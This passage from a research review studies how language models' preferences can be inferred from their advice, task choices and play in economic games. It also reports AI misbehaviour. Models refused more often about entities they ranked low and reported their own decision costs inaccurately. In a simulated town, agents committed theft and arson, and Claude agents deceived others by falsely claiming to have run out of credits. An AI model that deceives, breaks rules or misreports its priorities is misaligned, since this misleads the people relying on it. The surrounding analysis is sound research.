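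Refusals are less similar to the original question, since a model that refuses doesn't name an entity. Slama and colleagues repeated each request for donation advice until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused questions about the entities they ranked highest, they almost always gave the reason that the decision was personal. For the entities they ranked lowest, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time, and more often cited a need to stay neutral.

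However, a model could rank an organisation low and refuse to discuss it for the same reason. For instance, if training has taught the model to be careful around political controversy, it would rank controversial organisations low and refuse to discuss them, even if the ranking had no influence on the refusals. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training a model to rank one organisation differently and checking whether its refusals also change.

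To test performance, the researchers had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models in the prompt that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The rank correlation was 0.64, even though the difference in accuracy was small. Such a small difference is detectable because each entity's score is an average over 9,427 questions.

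The researchers also tested longer tasks, in which models used software tools to find information or solve computer security problems. They compared results for each model's five most preferred entities with those for its five least preferred and found no significant differences. This is little evidence either way, because a small effect would have been very hard to detect. Each model made 400 attempts at the security problems for each group of entities, so a difference of one percentage point would be four extra solutions.

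Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between advice and performance. Training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences when a model does a task for a user, and preferences might then have more influence in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to drive behaviour. Most of the results fit both explanations. Comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training would be a better test, since only the first explanation predicts that preferences would affect performance more in models with less of it.

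### Comparing stated values with chosen actions

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that models state in general terms with their decisions in concrete scenarios. A model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is also hypothetical, so the decision doesn't reveal what the model would do if it believed lives were at stake. The blogger lydianottingham criticises prompts that assign the model a human identity, such as an attractive man called Peter with an income of $80,000. The answer may then describe Peter's preferences instead of the assistant's.

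Wang and colleagues also cite work by Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between models' stated values and the actions they chose. The size of the measured gap depends partly on the method. Mahajan and colleagues found that agreement between stated values and choices in dilemmas changes greatly when models are allowed to give neutral answers.

A gap between stated values and behaviour is also less surprising when the stated value is very general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. Someone who values her health may still skip the gym on Thursday, and asking whether she intends to go that day would better predict what she does.

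*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about the same decision in both ways. The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on simplified medical cases. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. The researchers then found the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions. They also asked the model what penalties it would assign.

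Suppose the losses fitted to a model's decisions are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, diagnosing her as ill has an expected loss of 1 − p, and diagnosing her as healthy has an expected loss of 4p. The best decision is "healthy" if p is below 12.5%, "ill" if it is above 50%, and to defer in between. A patient with a 10% chance of disease should therefore be diagnosed as healthy, because 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 is less than 0.5. But if the model's stated loss for a missed case is 20, the expected loss of that diagnosis is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the model should defer. Diagnosing her as healthy would then contradict the stated losses but not the fitted ones.

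The table shows how often the models' decisions were the best ones according to each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

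The models' own reports predicted their decisions poorly, and tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some of the agreement is also trivial, because in some conditions the models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral explains. But a model that reported its priorities accurately should have scored well in the first column too.

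The fitted costs themselves changed, so the last column does not show that the models have stable preferences and merely lack good information. When Yamin and colleagues put the true probability of disease in the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if deferral had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. A more accurate test result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease, but not her view of how bad it is to miss a case. A simulation that changed only the models' estimates failed to predict how much their decisions would improve. Its predictions were much better when the researchers also used the new costs, though this is partly because they had fitted those costs to the new decisions.

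The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved the wrong way. So a user can't assume that a model will accurately apply the priorities she specifies.

Unlike the experiments on writing, these infer preferences from the same decisions that the preferences should explain. Predicting behaviour in a new task is harder. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts behaviour in games from preferences fitted to a model's answers to questions. Those preferences were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

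### Choices that cost something or lead to work

In the medical cases, the model's decisions had no consequences for any patient or for the model itself. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tried to attach a downside to the model's choices. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had programming problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

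In some sessions, the model could move freely. In others, after it had read four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room. Entry cost 20 coins for its favourite topics and 2 for the criticism. A third version instead paid the model 20 coins to enter the room with criticism and 2 to enter its favourite.

Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said they preferred and what they did, although these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. Unlike the donation advice, this behaviour involved a series of moves, since a model showed a preference for a room by repeatedly returning to it or staying there. But the models knew what each room contained, so they may have acted out the interests they thought an AI system should have. Tagliabue and Dung similarly note that the behaviour could reflect a tendency to please people or safeguards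 added by developers.

The prices are also hard to interpret. Paying is a cost to a person because she could have spent the money on something else. The rules apparently gave the models nothing to buy except entry to the rooms, and when the rooms paid the models to enter, the coins had no obvious use. A model might have ignored the coins because it strongly preferred some topics, or because the coins were worthless to it.

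In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then do the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing 80 or 160 words, and others were creative, such as inventing crossword clues. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required the same amount of text. A general preference for short answers can't explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of task equally. The difference was larger in more capable models.

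In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect size implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model that receives only one question at a time has little chance to act on this preference, but the preference could matter if a company lets a model decide which customer to help first.

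The models also strongly preferred questions that Wang and colleagues designed to elicit the kind of writing the models produce when they can write about anything. This links a model's choices to its behaviour in a separate setting, which the experiments with incentives failed to do. However, another language model helped write these questions, whereas people wrote the alternatives on Quora. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so prose quality may explain part of the result.

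Preferences between tasks may also reflect ability. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that when a model reports how much it would like to do a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it would perform. That could explain why models prefer explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, but it less naturally explains why they avoid sorting long lists of words, a task capable models can do well.

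Anthropic reports similar preferences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent tasks are, and how much agency they involve. Anthropic has also given some models a choice that affects real users. Tagliabue and Dung note that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can end a conversation that becomes abusive.

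These studies show that models have consistent preferences about what to do next, whereas the writing experiments tested preferences about events elsewhere in the world. Researchers could combine the two by offering a model an outcome it prefers in exchange for more tedious work. For example, the model could choose between sorting 80 words to benefit a charity it ranks low and sorting 160 to benefit one it ranks high. This would avoid the problem of training for uniform quality, because the model would decide how much work to take on, not how well to do it. If its ranking of charities motivates it, it should choose the longer list more often than it does when both lists benefit the same charity.

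## Inferring preferences from play in games with other agents

Economists call a situation a game when the result for each participant depends on the others' choices as well as its own. AI agents are in a game when they negotiate, trade or share a limited resource, but a model choosing which of two lists to sort is not, because the result depends only on its own choice. A model's moves in a game affect what it and the other players receive, so they are appealing as evidence of its preferences, but they are harder to interpret than its answers to a question.

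In one public goods game, two players each have ten tokens and decide at the same time how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. If both players keep everything, they end with ten tokens each, and if both contribute everything, they end with twelve each. But whatever the partner does, each contributed token leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all players act that way.

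A language model that contributes its tokens may care about its partner. If it gives the partner's payoff a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w, each token it contributes lowers its utility by 0.6 × (1 − w) and raises it by 0.8 × w. Contributing therefore increases its utility overall if w is greater than 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

A completely selfish model might also contribute if the game has two rounds and the partner copies the model's previous move. Contributing a token in the first round costs the model 0.6 tokens, but the partner then contributes one more token in the second round, which earns the model 0.8. Over the two rounds, each player ends up 0.2 tokens better off. A model that plans ahead should therefore contribute in the first round whatever its value of w, so we can't infer from this move how much it cares about the partner. Its choice depends on w only in the second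 round, when the partner can no longer respond.

The model may also mispredict its partner's behavior. A selfish model that expects its partner to copy it will contribute in the first round even if the partner never contributes, and an observer might mistake this for generosity. Short planning can have the opposite effect. A model with a w of 0.4 gives its partner's payoff nearly as much weight as its own, but if it considers only the current round, it will keep its tokens and look completely selfish.

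### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this problem has no general solution. They describe a chooser by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns what it wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the behaviour in question whatever the chooser wants. Here are two descriptions of a model that contributes everything:

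- It wants its partner to have more, and always takes the option it values most.
- It wants its partner to have less, and always takes the option it values least.

The two descriptions predict the same decision in every situation, so more data can't distinguish them. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the chooser would do in each one.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the second description is hardly more complex than the first, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description in a reasonable programming language, and adding two minus signs to a program for the first description gives the second. Some of the shortest descriptions are useless, such as one in which the chooser gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does, which is Shah's construction again. They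 also argue, informally and without a proof, that a realistic description of a person would be longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rationally they act. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't be inferred from observation alone.

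Researchers who fit utilities to language models need such assumptions too. Under the exponential choice rule that Ortega and Braun derive, choices depend only on the product of precision and utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Requiring precision to be positive excludes the reversed description without any evidence against it. This seems safe for a system that can win a game when told to, but it is less safe to assume that a model plans equally well whatever its goal.

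Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came close to the complete knowledge that the theorem assumes. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas, first in ordinary language and then as programs. Some prompts asked for a selfish or opportunistic strategy, and others for an altruistic or collective one. The researchers ran each program against all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce in a seven-round game with four players.

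In all three dilemmas, Gemini's selfish and collective programs were the most alike. Even a complete record of what the programs do wouldn't show why. Gemini may have given the instruction little weight, treated similar strategies as serving both aims, or translated different aims into similar code. The descriptions in ordinary language could help distinguish these explanations, but only if we assume that they accurately reflect the model's aims.

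### Unforgiving play and unused predictions

Some research describes how models play but doesn't fit a utility function to their moves. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play two-player games with two possible moves against other models, simple programmed strategies and people. An earlier version, from 2023, reports 1,224 ten-round games between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all three, but the games still illustrate how the same moves can have different causes.

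The models did best in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, if its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even when the partner cooperated from then on. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

The payoffs were the same in both cases. If we fitted a utility function to GPT-4's moves and ignored its beliefs, we would have to conclude that it had started to care more about its partner. It is simpler to suppose that its expectations changed, because a single defection says less about a partner who makes mistakes. (GPT-4 may also have read the sentence as a hint that it should forgive.)

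The models did worse in games that require coordination. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players get something only if they make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. For example, two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. A fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when its partner alternated between the options.

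GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, so a mistaken belief doesn't explain its choices. Selfishness doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4 received nothing in the rounds when the two choices differed and would have earned more by following its partner. It seems to have predicted its partner's moves without using those predictions to choose its own. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it coordinated better, including with people. The extra step gave GPT-4 more computation for the choice and put the prediction in its context. A utility function fitted to the original moves would have had to treat GPT-4's failure of planning as a preference.

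### Working backwards from moves to preferences

Inverse game theory infers what players want from how they play, the reverse of the usual direction in game theory. It extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a single agent's reward function from its behaviour. In a game, the researcher also has to model what each player expects the others to do. One approach, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that all players choose by a noisy rule and have correct expectations about how noisy the others are.

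In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts have a language model play against a scripted partner and state the partner's rule in the prompt. They assume that the language model plans with this rule in mind, so they do not have to estimate its expectations. They estimate its preferences and its errors together, and call the result the Preference-Behavior Model.

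The preference part is a utility function for the result of a game:

U = (1/10) × {θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenvE}.

X is the language model's total payoff in tokens, Y is its partner's, and E measures the effect on the environment, which the prompt reports separately from the tokens. The altruism weight θa is the w of the earlier example. θm weights payoffs as a whole, and θenv weights the environment. A positive θeq represents a dislike of unequal payoffs, and a negative one a liking for them. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, sets the unit. The researchers require θm + |θeq| + θenv = 1 because choices alone can't distinguish larger weights from higher precision.

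The inequality term shows how much a fitted preference depends on which motives the formula includes. In a single round of the public goods game, the difference between the two payoffs is 1.4 times the difference between the two contributions. A model that cared only about equality would therefore contribute as much as it expected its partner to, which looks like reciprocity. A model that cared only about the two payoffs should contribute either all ten tokens or none, because each token contributed would change its utility by the same amount.

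The behavioural part has five parameters, each of which can produce moves that resemble the effect of a preference.

| Parameter | What it measures | How it could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, β | How reliably the model picks the action with the highest value | A selfish model sometimes contributes |
| Discount factor, δ | How much later rounds count | A model keeps tokens that its partner would have repaid |
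| One-step planning, ω | Probability that a decision considers only the current round | The same |
| Repetition, b | Tendency to repeat the previous action | A model goes on contributing out of habit |
| Lapse rate, ε | Probability of choosing completely at random | A model contributes for no reason |

To predict a move, the researchers first calculate the value of each action in two ways. The full calculation works backwards from the last round and discounts later rounds by δ. The one-step calculation ignores later rounds. In each case, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ + bR), where Q is the action's value and R is 1 if it repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. The two sets of probabilities, p_full and p_one, are then combined with the lapse rate:

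P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of possible actions.

In the two-round game with a partner who copies, suppose the language model can contribute either all ten tokens or none. It is completely selfish, with β = 5, δ = 1, ω = 0.3, b = 2 and ε = 0.1. If it contributes in the first round, it loses 6 tokens then and gains 8 later, for a net gain of 2 tokens, or 0.2 in units of utility. So p_full is 1/(1 + e^(−5 × 0.2)), or 73%. The one-step calculation includes only the loss of 0.6, so p_one is 5%. The combined probability is 0.9 × (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 5%) + 5%, or about 52%.

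A selfish model has no reason to contribute in the second and last round. But this one tends to repeat its previous choice, so its probability of contributing is about 29% if it contributed in the first round, compared with 6% if it kept its tokens. A model that puts no weight on its partner's payoff can therefore contribute even in the last round.

### Telling a weak preference from a mistake

Suppose now that a language model plays only one round, with the same all-or-nothing choice, and contributes 30% of the time. Each row of the table describes a model that would do this. The last column shows how often the same model would contribute if each token returned 0.6 to the giver and 0.9 to the partner.

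| Weight on partner | Precision | Lapse rate | Contributes when returns are 0.4 and 0.8 | Contributes when returns are 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 30% | 36% |
| 0 | Very high | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 21 | 0 | 30% | 93% |

The first model is selfish but imprecise. Contributing everything lowers its utility by 0.6, so it contributes with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.4 × 0.6)), or about 30%. The second keeps its tokens except when it lapses, and half of its lapses are contributions. The third gives its partner's payoff some weight, but not quite enough to prefer contributing. Contributing lowers its utility by only 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.04, but its precision is high enough that it also contributes about 30% of the time.

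With the new returns, the third model gains 0.12 by contributing, so it nearly always does. The two selfish models hardly change their behavior. Varying the payoffs can therefore distinguish concern for the partner from noise, provided the model's precision and lapse rate stay the same as the payoffs vary. Telling the two selfish models apart would require more extreme payoffs.

Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters by Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that represents how plausible each combination of parameters is before they see any moves. For each combination, they multiply together the probabilities of all the moves the language model made. They then weight this product by the prior to get the combination's plausibility given those moves. An algorithm draws a large sample of combinations in proportion to their plausibility. If either selfishness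 or short planning could explain a low contribution, the sample includes both explanations, which makes the estimate of θa more uncertain.

The prior favours careful, far-sighted players. Under it, players plan only one step ahead in 20% of decisions on average and lapse in another 20%, and the probability that their precision is above 10 is about 95%. A precision of 1.4, as in the first row, would need strong support from the data. When several explanations fit the moves about equally well, the estimates will therefore favour preferences over imprecision as the explanation. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong describe. It is a reasonable starting point, but less obviously so for a model like GPT-4, which failed to use its own predictions.

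### Three dilemmas and fifteen questionnaires

The researchers tested three open-weight models that they could run on their own computers: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games of one to five rounds. In every round, both players received ten new tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

The public goods game worked like the running example, except that both returns ranged from 0.525 to 0.975. Contributions helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others, so a model would sometimes have to harm the environment to help its partner.

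In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions bring no direct return, but if the two players together contribute less than a threshold, they may lose some or all of the tokens they kept. Suppose each player starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 4, and missing the threshold brings a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish player can expect to end with 1 token by contributing nothing, or keep 4 by contributing the missing 6. If the chance of loss is 50%, the selfish player does better by contributing nothing, which leaves an expected 5 tokens. The same contribution can therefore be selfish or generous, depending on the scenario.

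In the common-pool dilemma, players share a resource, such as a fishery, that can collapse if they take too much. Each player chooses how much effort to put into extraction, and the return on effort falls as the total effort rises. In one version, a player who puts in x while the partner puts in 4 earns an extra amount proportional to x × (8 − x). This amount is largest when x is 4, so here, too, a player who shows restraint may be purely selfish.

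Some scripted partners always made the same choice, some copied the model's last move, and some punished it for one round if it contributed too little or extracted too much. The researchers selected 500 scenarios per game and varied the payoffs, the number of rounds, the players' starting wealth and the size of the environmental effects. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 runs for each combination of game, model and set of instructions.

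They also gave the models 15 questionnaires and allocation tasks, most of them established in research on people. Some asked a model to divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient. Others let it keep tokens or give them to an environmental organisation, or use them to retire European emission permits. Because these are one-off choices, the researchers fitted the same utility function with only precision and lapses as sources of error.

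### Generous answers and selfish play

When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, the estimates from the questionnaires and the games differed. In the questionnaires, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's, but in the games they gave almost no weight to their partner's. They also appeared much more concerned about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. They showed little concern about inequality in either.

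The difference is large in practice. A player who weighs both payoffs equally should contribute to the public good whenever the two returns add up to more than 1, ignoring the environment and unequal exchange rates between the players. A selfish player should contribute nothing in the last round.

To check whether difficulties with planning could explain the gap, the researchers looked only at last rounds, where later consequences no longer matter. They predicted the models' moves from the questionnaire parameters and compared the predicted payoffs with the actual ones. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners received little. Gemma showed a similar but weaker pattern.

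Short planning can't account for this result. A mistaken hope of repayment is also an unlikely explanation, since the prompt stated the partner's rule and no further round followed. The partners' substantial earnings in the other two games don't show concern for them, because preventing a collective loss or limiting extraction often benefits both players.

The questionnaires may encourage generous answers. Dividing money with a stranger is a well-known test of generosity, and a model's training text probably often describes how decent people behave in it. One result supports this explanation: when the prompt described a character who gave no weight to the environment, the average estimate of that weight was still 0.21 in the questionnaires, compared with 0.03 in the games.

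The games may also encourage selfish play. A model might play as if the goal were to collect as many tokens as possible, or as if there were little point in being generous to a partner that follows a script. Cook and colleagues saw a similar shift when they hid the social context of their money games.

A further experiment could help to separate these explanations. In the last round against a partner whose move is known, the model in effect chooses among eleven pairs of payoffs. Researchers could offer the same eleven pairs as a plain allocation task. If the model became generous, the new description would have caused the change, because the consequences would be identical. Whatever the result, the experiment would not show which description brings out the model's real preferences, or whether it has any that apply to both.

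### Playing a character with known preferences

The researchers also wrote prompts that described, in words, 24 personas with different priorities. One persona cared only about its own payoff, another only about the environment, and others combined several aims, including greater inequality. Each persona had a numerical target for every weight that applied to it, except one that cared about nothing in the game.

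The estimates followed the targets closely overall, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the questionnaires. Characters who cared only about their own payoff were easy to tell from those who cared only about other people's. In the games, the average estimate of θa was 0.05 when the target was 0 and 0.93 when the target was 1.

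Intermediate weights were much harder to tell apart. Personas with a target weight on payoffs of 1/3 had an average estimate of 0.47 in the games, and those with a target of 1/2 had an average of 0.48. Many of the targets are at the extremes, so a method that could only tell strong concern from none would still produce a high correlation. These averages combine personas that differ in other ways, so some individual personas may be easier to distinguish.

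Part of the blurring may come from the prompts. A prompt that tells a model to care deeply about its own payoff and about the environment doesn't imply that the two should count exactly equally. The researchers set the targets by interpreting their own words numerically, so a model that interpreted them differently would not be making an error.

An estimate can depend heavily on the game. For the character who cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in that game, and may also have had more trouble working out how extraction, regrowth and collapse would affect the resource. If they made errors that the five behavioural parameters don't describe, those errors could appear in the fit as a lack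 of concern for the environment.

To check whether departures from the targets were more than estimation error, Abels and colleagues predicted moves in scenarios they hadn't used for fitting. Their predictions were better when they estimated preferences and behavioural parameters together than when they assumed that the models acted perfectly on the intended preferences, or when they fixed the preferences at their targets and estimated only the behavioural parameters. The second comparison is more informative because both versions allow for the same kinds of error. It suggests that the models departed systematically from their instructions. Leaving out the behavioural parameters also made the predictions worse.

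### From one game to another

If the estimates describe lasting priorities, those from one game should help predict play in another. Across personas, the environmental and payoff weights from one game matched those from another more closely than the questionnaire weights did, and about as closely as the intended targets did, sometimes more closely. The questionnaires did nearly as well for inequality, and the sources differed less for altruism. Results for Muse were less consistent than for the other two models.

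The researchers then used all the parameters from one game, without adjusting them, to predict individual moves in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the intended preferences. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy. In this dilemma, contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool dilemma. Parameters from the common-pool dilemma poorly predicted the balance of payoffs and environmental effects in the public goods game.

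This is better evidence of consistency than a good fit within a single game. But the predictions use preferences and behavioural parameters together, so part of their success may come from a model's habits rather than its preferences. Transferring only the preferences, and re-estimating the behavioural parameters in each game, would isolate the preferences' contribution.

The other weakness is that most of the comparisons involve personas. The same persona description appeared in the prompt for every game, so consistent estimates may show only that a model follows the same instruction in similar ways. Only the games without a persona test whether a model has priorities of its own. Without a persona, the models showed almost no altruism in any of the three games, but every model gave the environment more weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool dilemma.

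### Assumptions the estimates depend on

The utility function leaves out many possible motives, such as a wish to reward kind partners and punish unkind ones. The Preference-Behavior Model also has no parameter for a rule such as always contributing half. If a language model contributes five tokens in every round because it considers half a fair share, the fit might attribute this to a dislike of inequality when the partner also contributes five, and to a habit of repetition when the partner doesn't. The fitted weights would then describe the closest available substitute for the language model's actual motive.

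Each game had only one description, and each persona had only one wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that changes of context can alter a model's choices much more than paraphrases do, so the near-zero weight on partners might not hold if the games involved, say, hospital budgets instead of community projects.

The partners were also unusually predictable. No game lasted more than five rounds, and the models always knew the partner's rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimates would predict play in longer games or against partners who adapt. With an unknown partner, researchers would have to estimate the model's expectations as well as its preferences, and errors in the first would cause errors in the second. For example, if a selfish model contributed because it wrongly expected repayment, researchers who missed that expectation could conclude that the model was generous.

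Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together does not uniquely separate them. The personas partly solve this problem by giving a model a known goal. If a model told to care only about its own payoff still contributes in the last round of a public goods game, we can treat those contributions as a measure of its errors and assume the same error rate when it plays without a persona. That assumption may fail, because a model may plan more carefully for a goal stated in the prompt than for one it has to supply itself.

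## Whether preferences stay stable over long interaction in groups

Suppose one of four flatmates washes everyone's dishes each evening for a month and then stops. Her preferences may have changed, so that she cares less about having a clean kitchen. Her beliefs about others may have changed, so that she no longer expects her flatmates ever to take a turn. Or her incentives may have changed, because her flatmates have hired a cleaner and washing up no longer achieves anything. Her behaviour would look the same in all three cases.

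When language models interact over hundreds of moves, they learn about each other, gain or lose resources and sometimes make new rules. Abels and colleagues limited these changes in their games by telling each model its partner's rule and stopping after at most five rounds.

Researchers can attribute a change in a model's choices to its preferences only if they offer it the same choice early and late in the interaction, with the same consequences and the same information about what the others will do. They should ask the question several times at each point to measure noise, and include a comparison model that works alone on an equally long task, because length by itself may change behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found little drift as unrelated software records accumulated, but those records weren't the model's own decisions.

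In the experiments below, the models' parameters stay fixed, so only the text in an agent's prompt changes between the first day and the last. A change in its preferences would therefore mean that the accumulated text had changed how the model ranks the same outcomes.

### A hundred steps alone

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested the effect of interaction length on models working alone. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, do four simple tasks for 100 steps, with ten trials per model. At each step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two whole numbers.

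- **Sustainability:** harvest from a stock that regrows faster when more of it is left.
- **Single homeostasis:** keep one randomly fluctuating quantity within 10 units of a target.
- **Double homeostasis:** do the same for two independent quantities.
- **Balancing:** divide up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each extra unit is worth less as a total grows, and there is a penalty for letting the totals diverge.

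Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity. With two, they often began well but then increased one of them without limit. The table lists examples the researchers chose to illustrate this.

| Task | Model | Runaway behaviour began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double homeostasis | GPT-4o mini | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | One quantity almost 11,000 above target |
| Double homeostasis | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity about 230 above target |
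| Double homeostasis | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One quantity 131 above target |
| Balancing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Balancing, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often such failures occurred, and some trials succeeded throughout. The starting points are also approximate, because in the third example the quantity was already 48 above its target at step 62.

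The researchers compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, but the models weren't maximising the rewards in the task. In the first example, GPT-4o mini added 325 units at step 99, which earned 325 points under the scoring rule, but the penalty for being so far above the target was about 110,000 points. In the fourth example, adding one unit to the neglected total would have been worth about seven times as much as adding one to the other total.

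One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models were repeating their own earlier actions, and the numbers fit this well. In the last example, GPT-4o mini first split its ten units into 5 and 5, then shifted one unit at a time until the split was 0 and 10, where it stayed. In the first, it added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps, and was still raising the amount by 5 at a time near the end. A system maximizing the amount would have no reason to raise it so evenly, so these steps look more like the continuation of a number pattern.

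Repetition also explains a failure that maximisation doesn't. In one sustainability trial, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It continued even after the stock reached its limit of 20, when it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the stock.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a separate post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta, adds that the models usually don't recover once they begin to fail. The same thing would happen if the models were copying their past actions, since each repeated action makes the pattern longer. The tasks don't require memory of earlier steps, so researchers could test this explanation by showing the model only the current state. If it still failed in the same way, it couldn't be copying its past actions.

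### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed groups of agents for 15 days in a simulation built by their employer, Emergence AI. Each of five towns had ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 possible actions. The agents kept memories and diaries, needed energy to survive and could vote on new laws. The initial rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, among other things. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town used a mixture of the four models.

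The table shows how many agents survived in each single-model town, and what share of each model's actions were thefts, punches or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

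The Grok agents all died within four days. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, while the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed cases of deception, with 18, mostly involving agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits.

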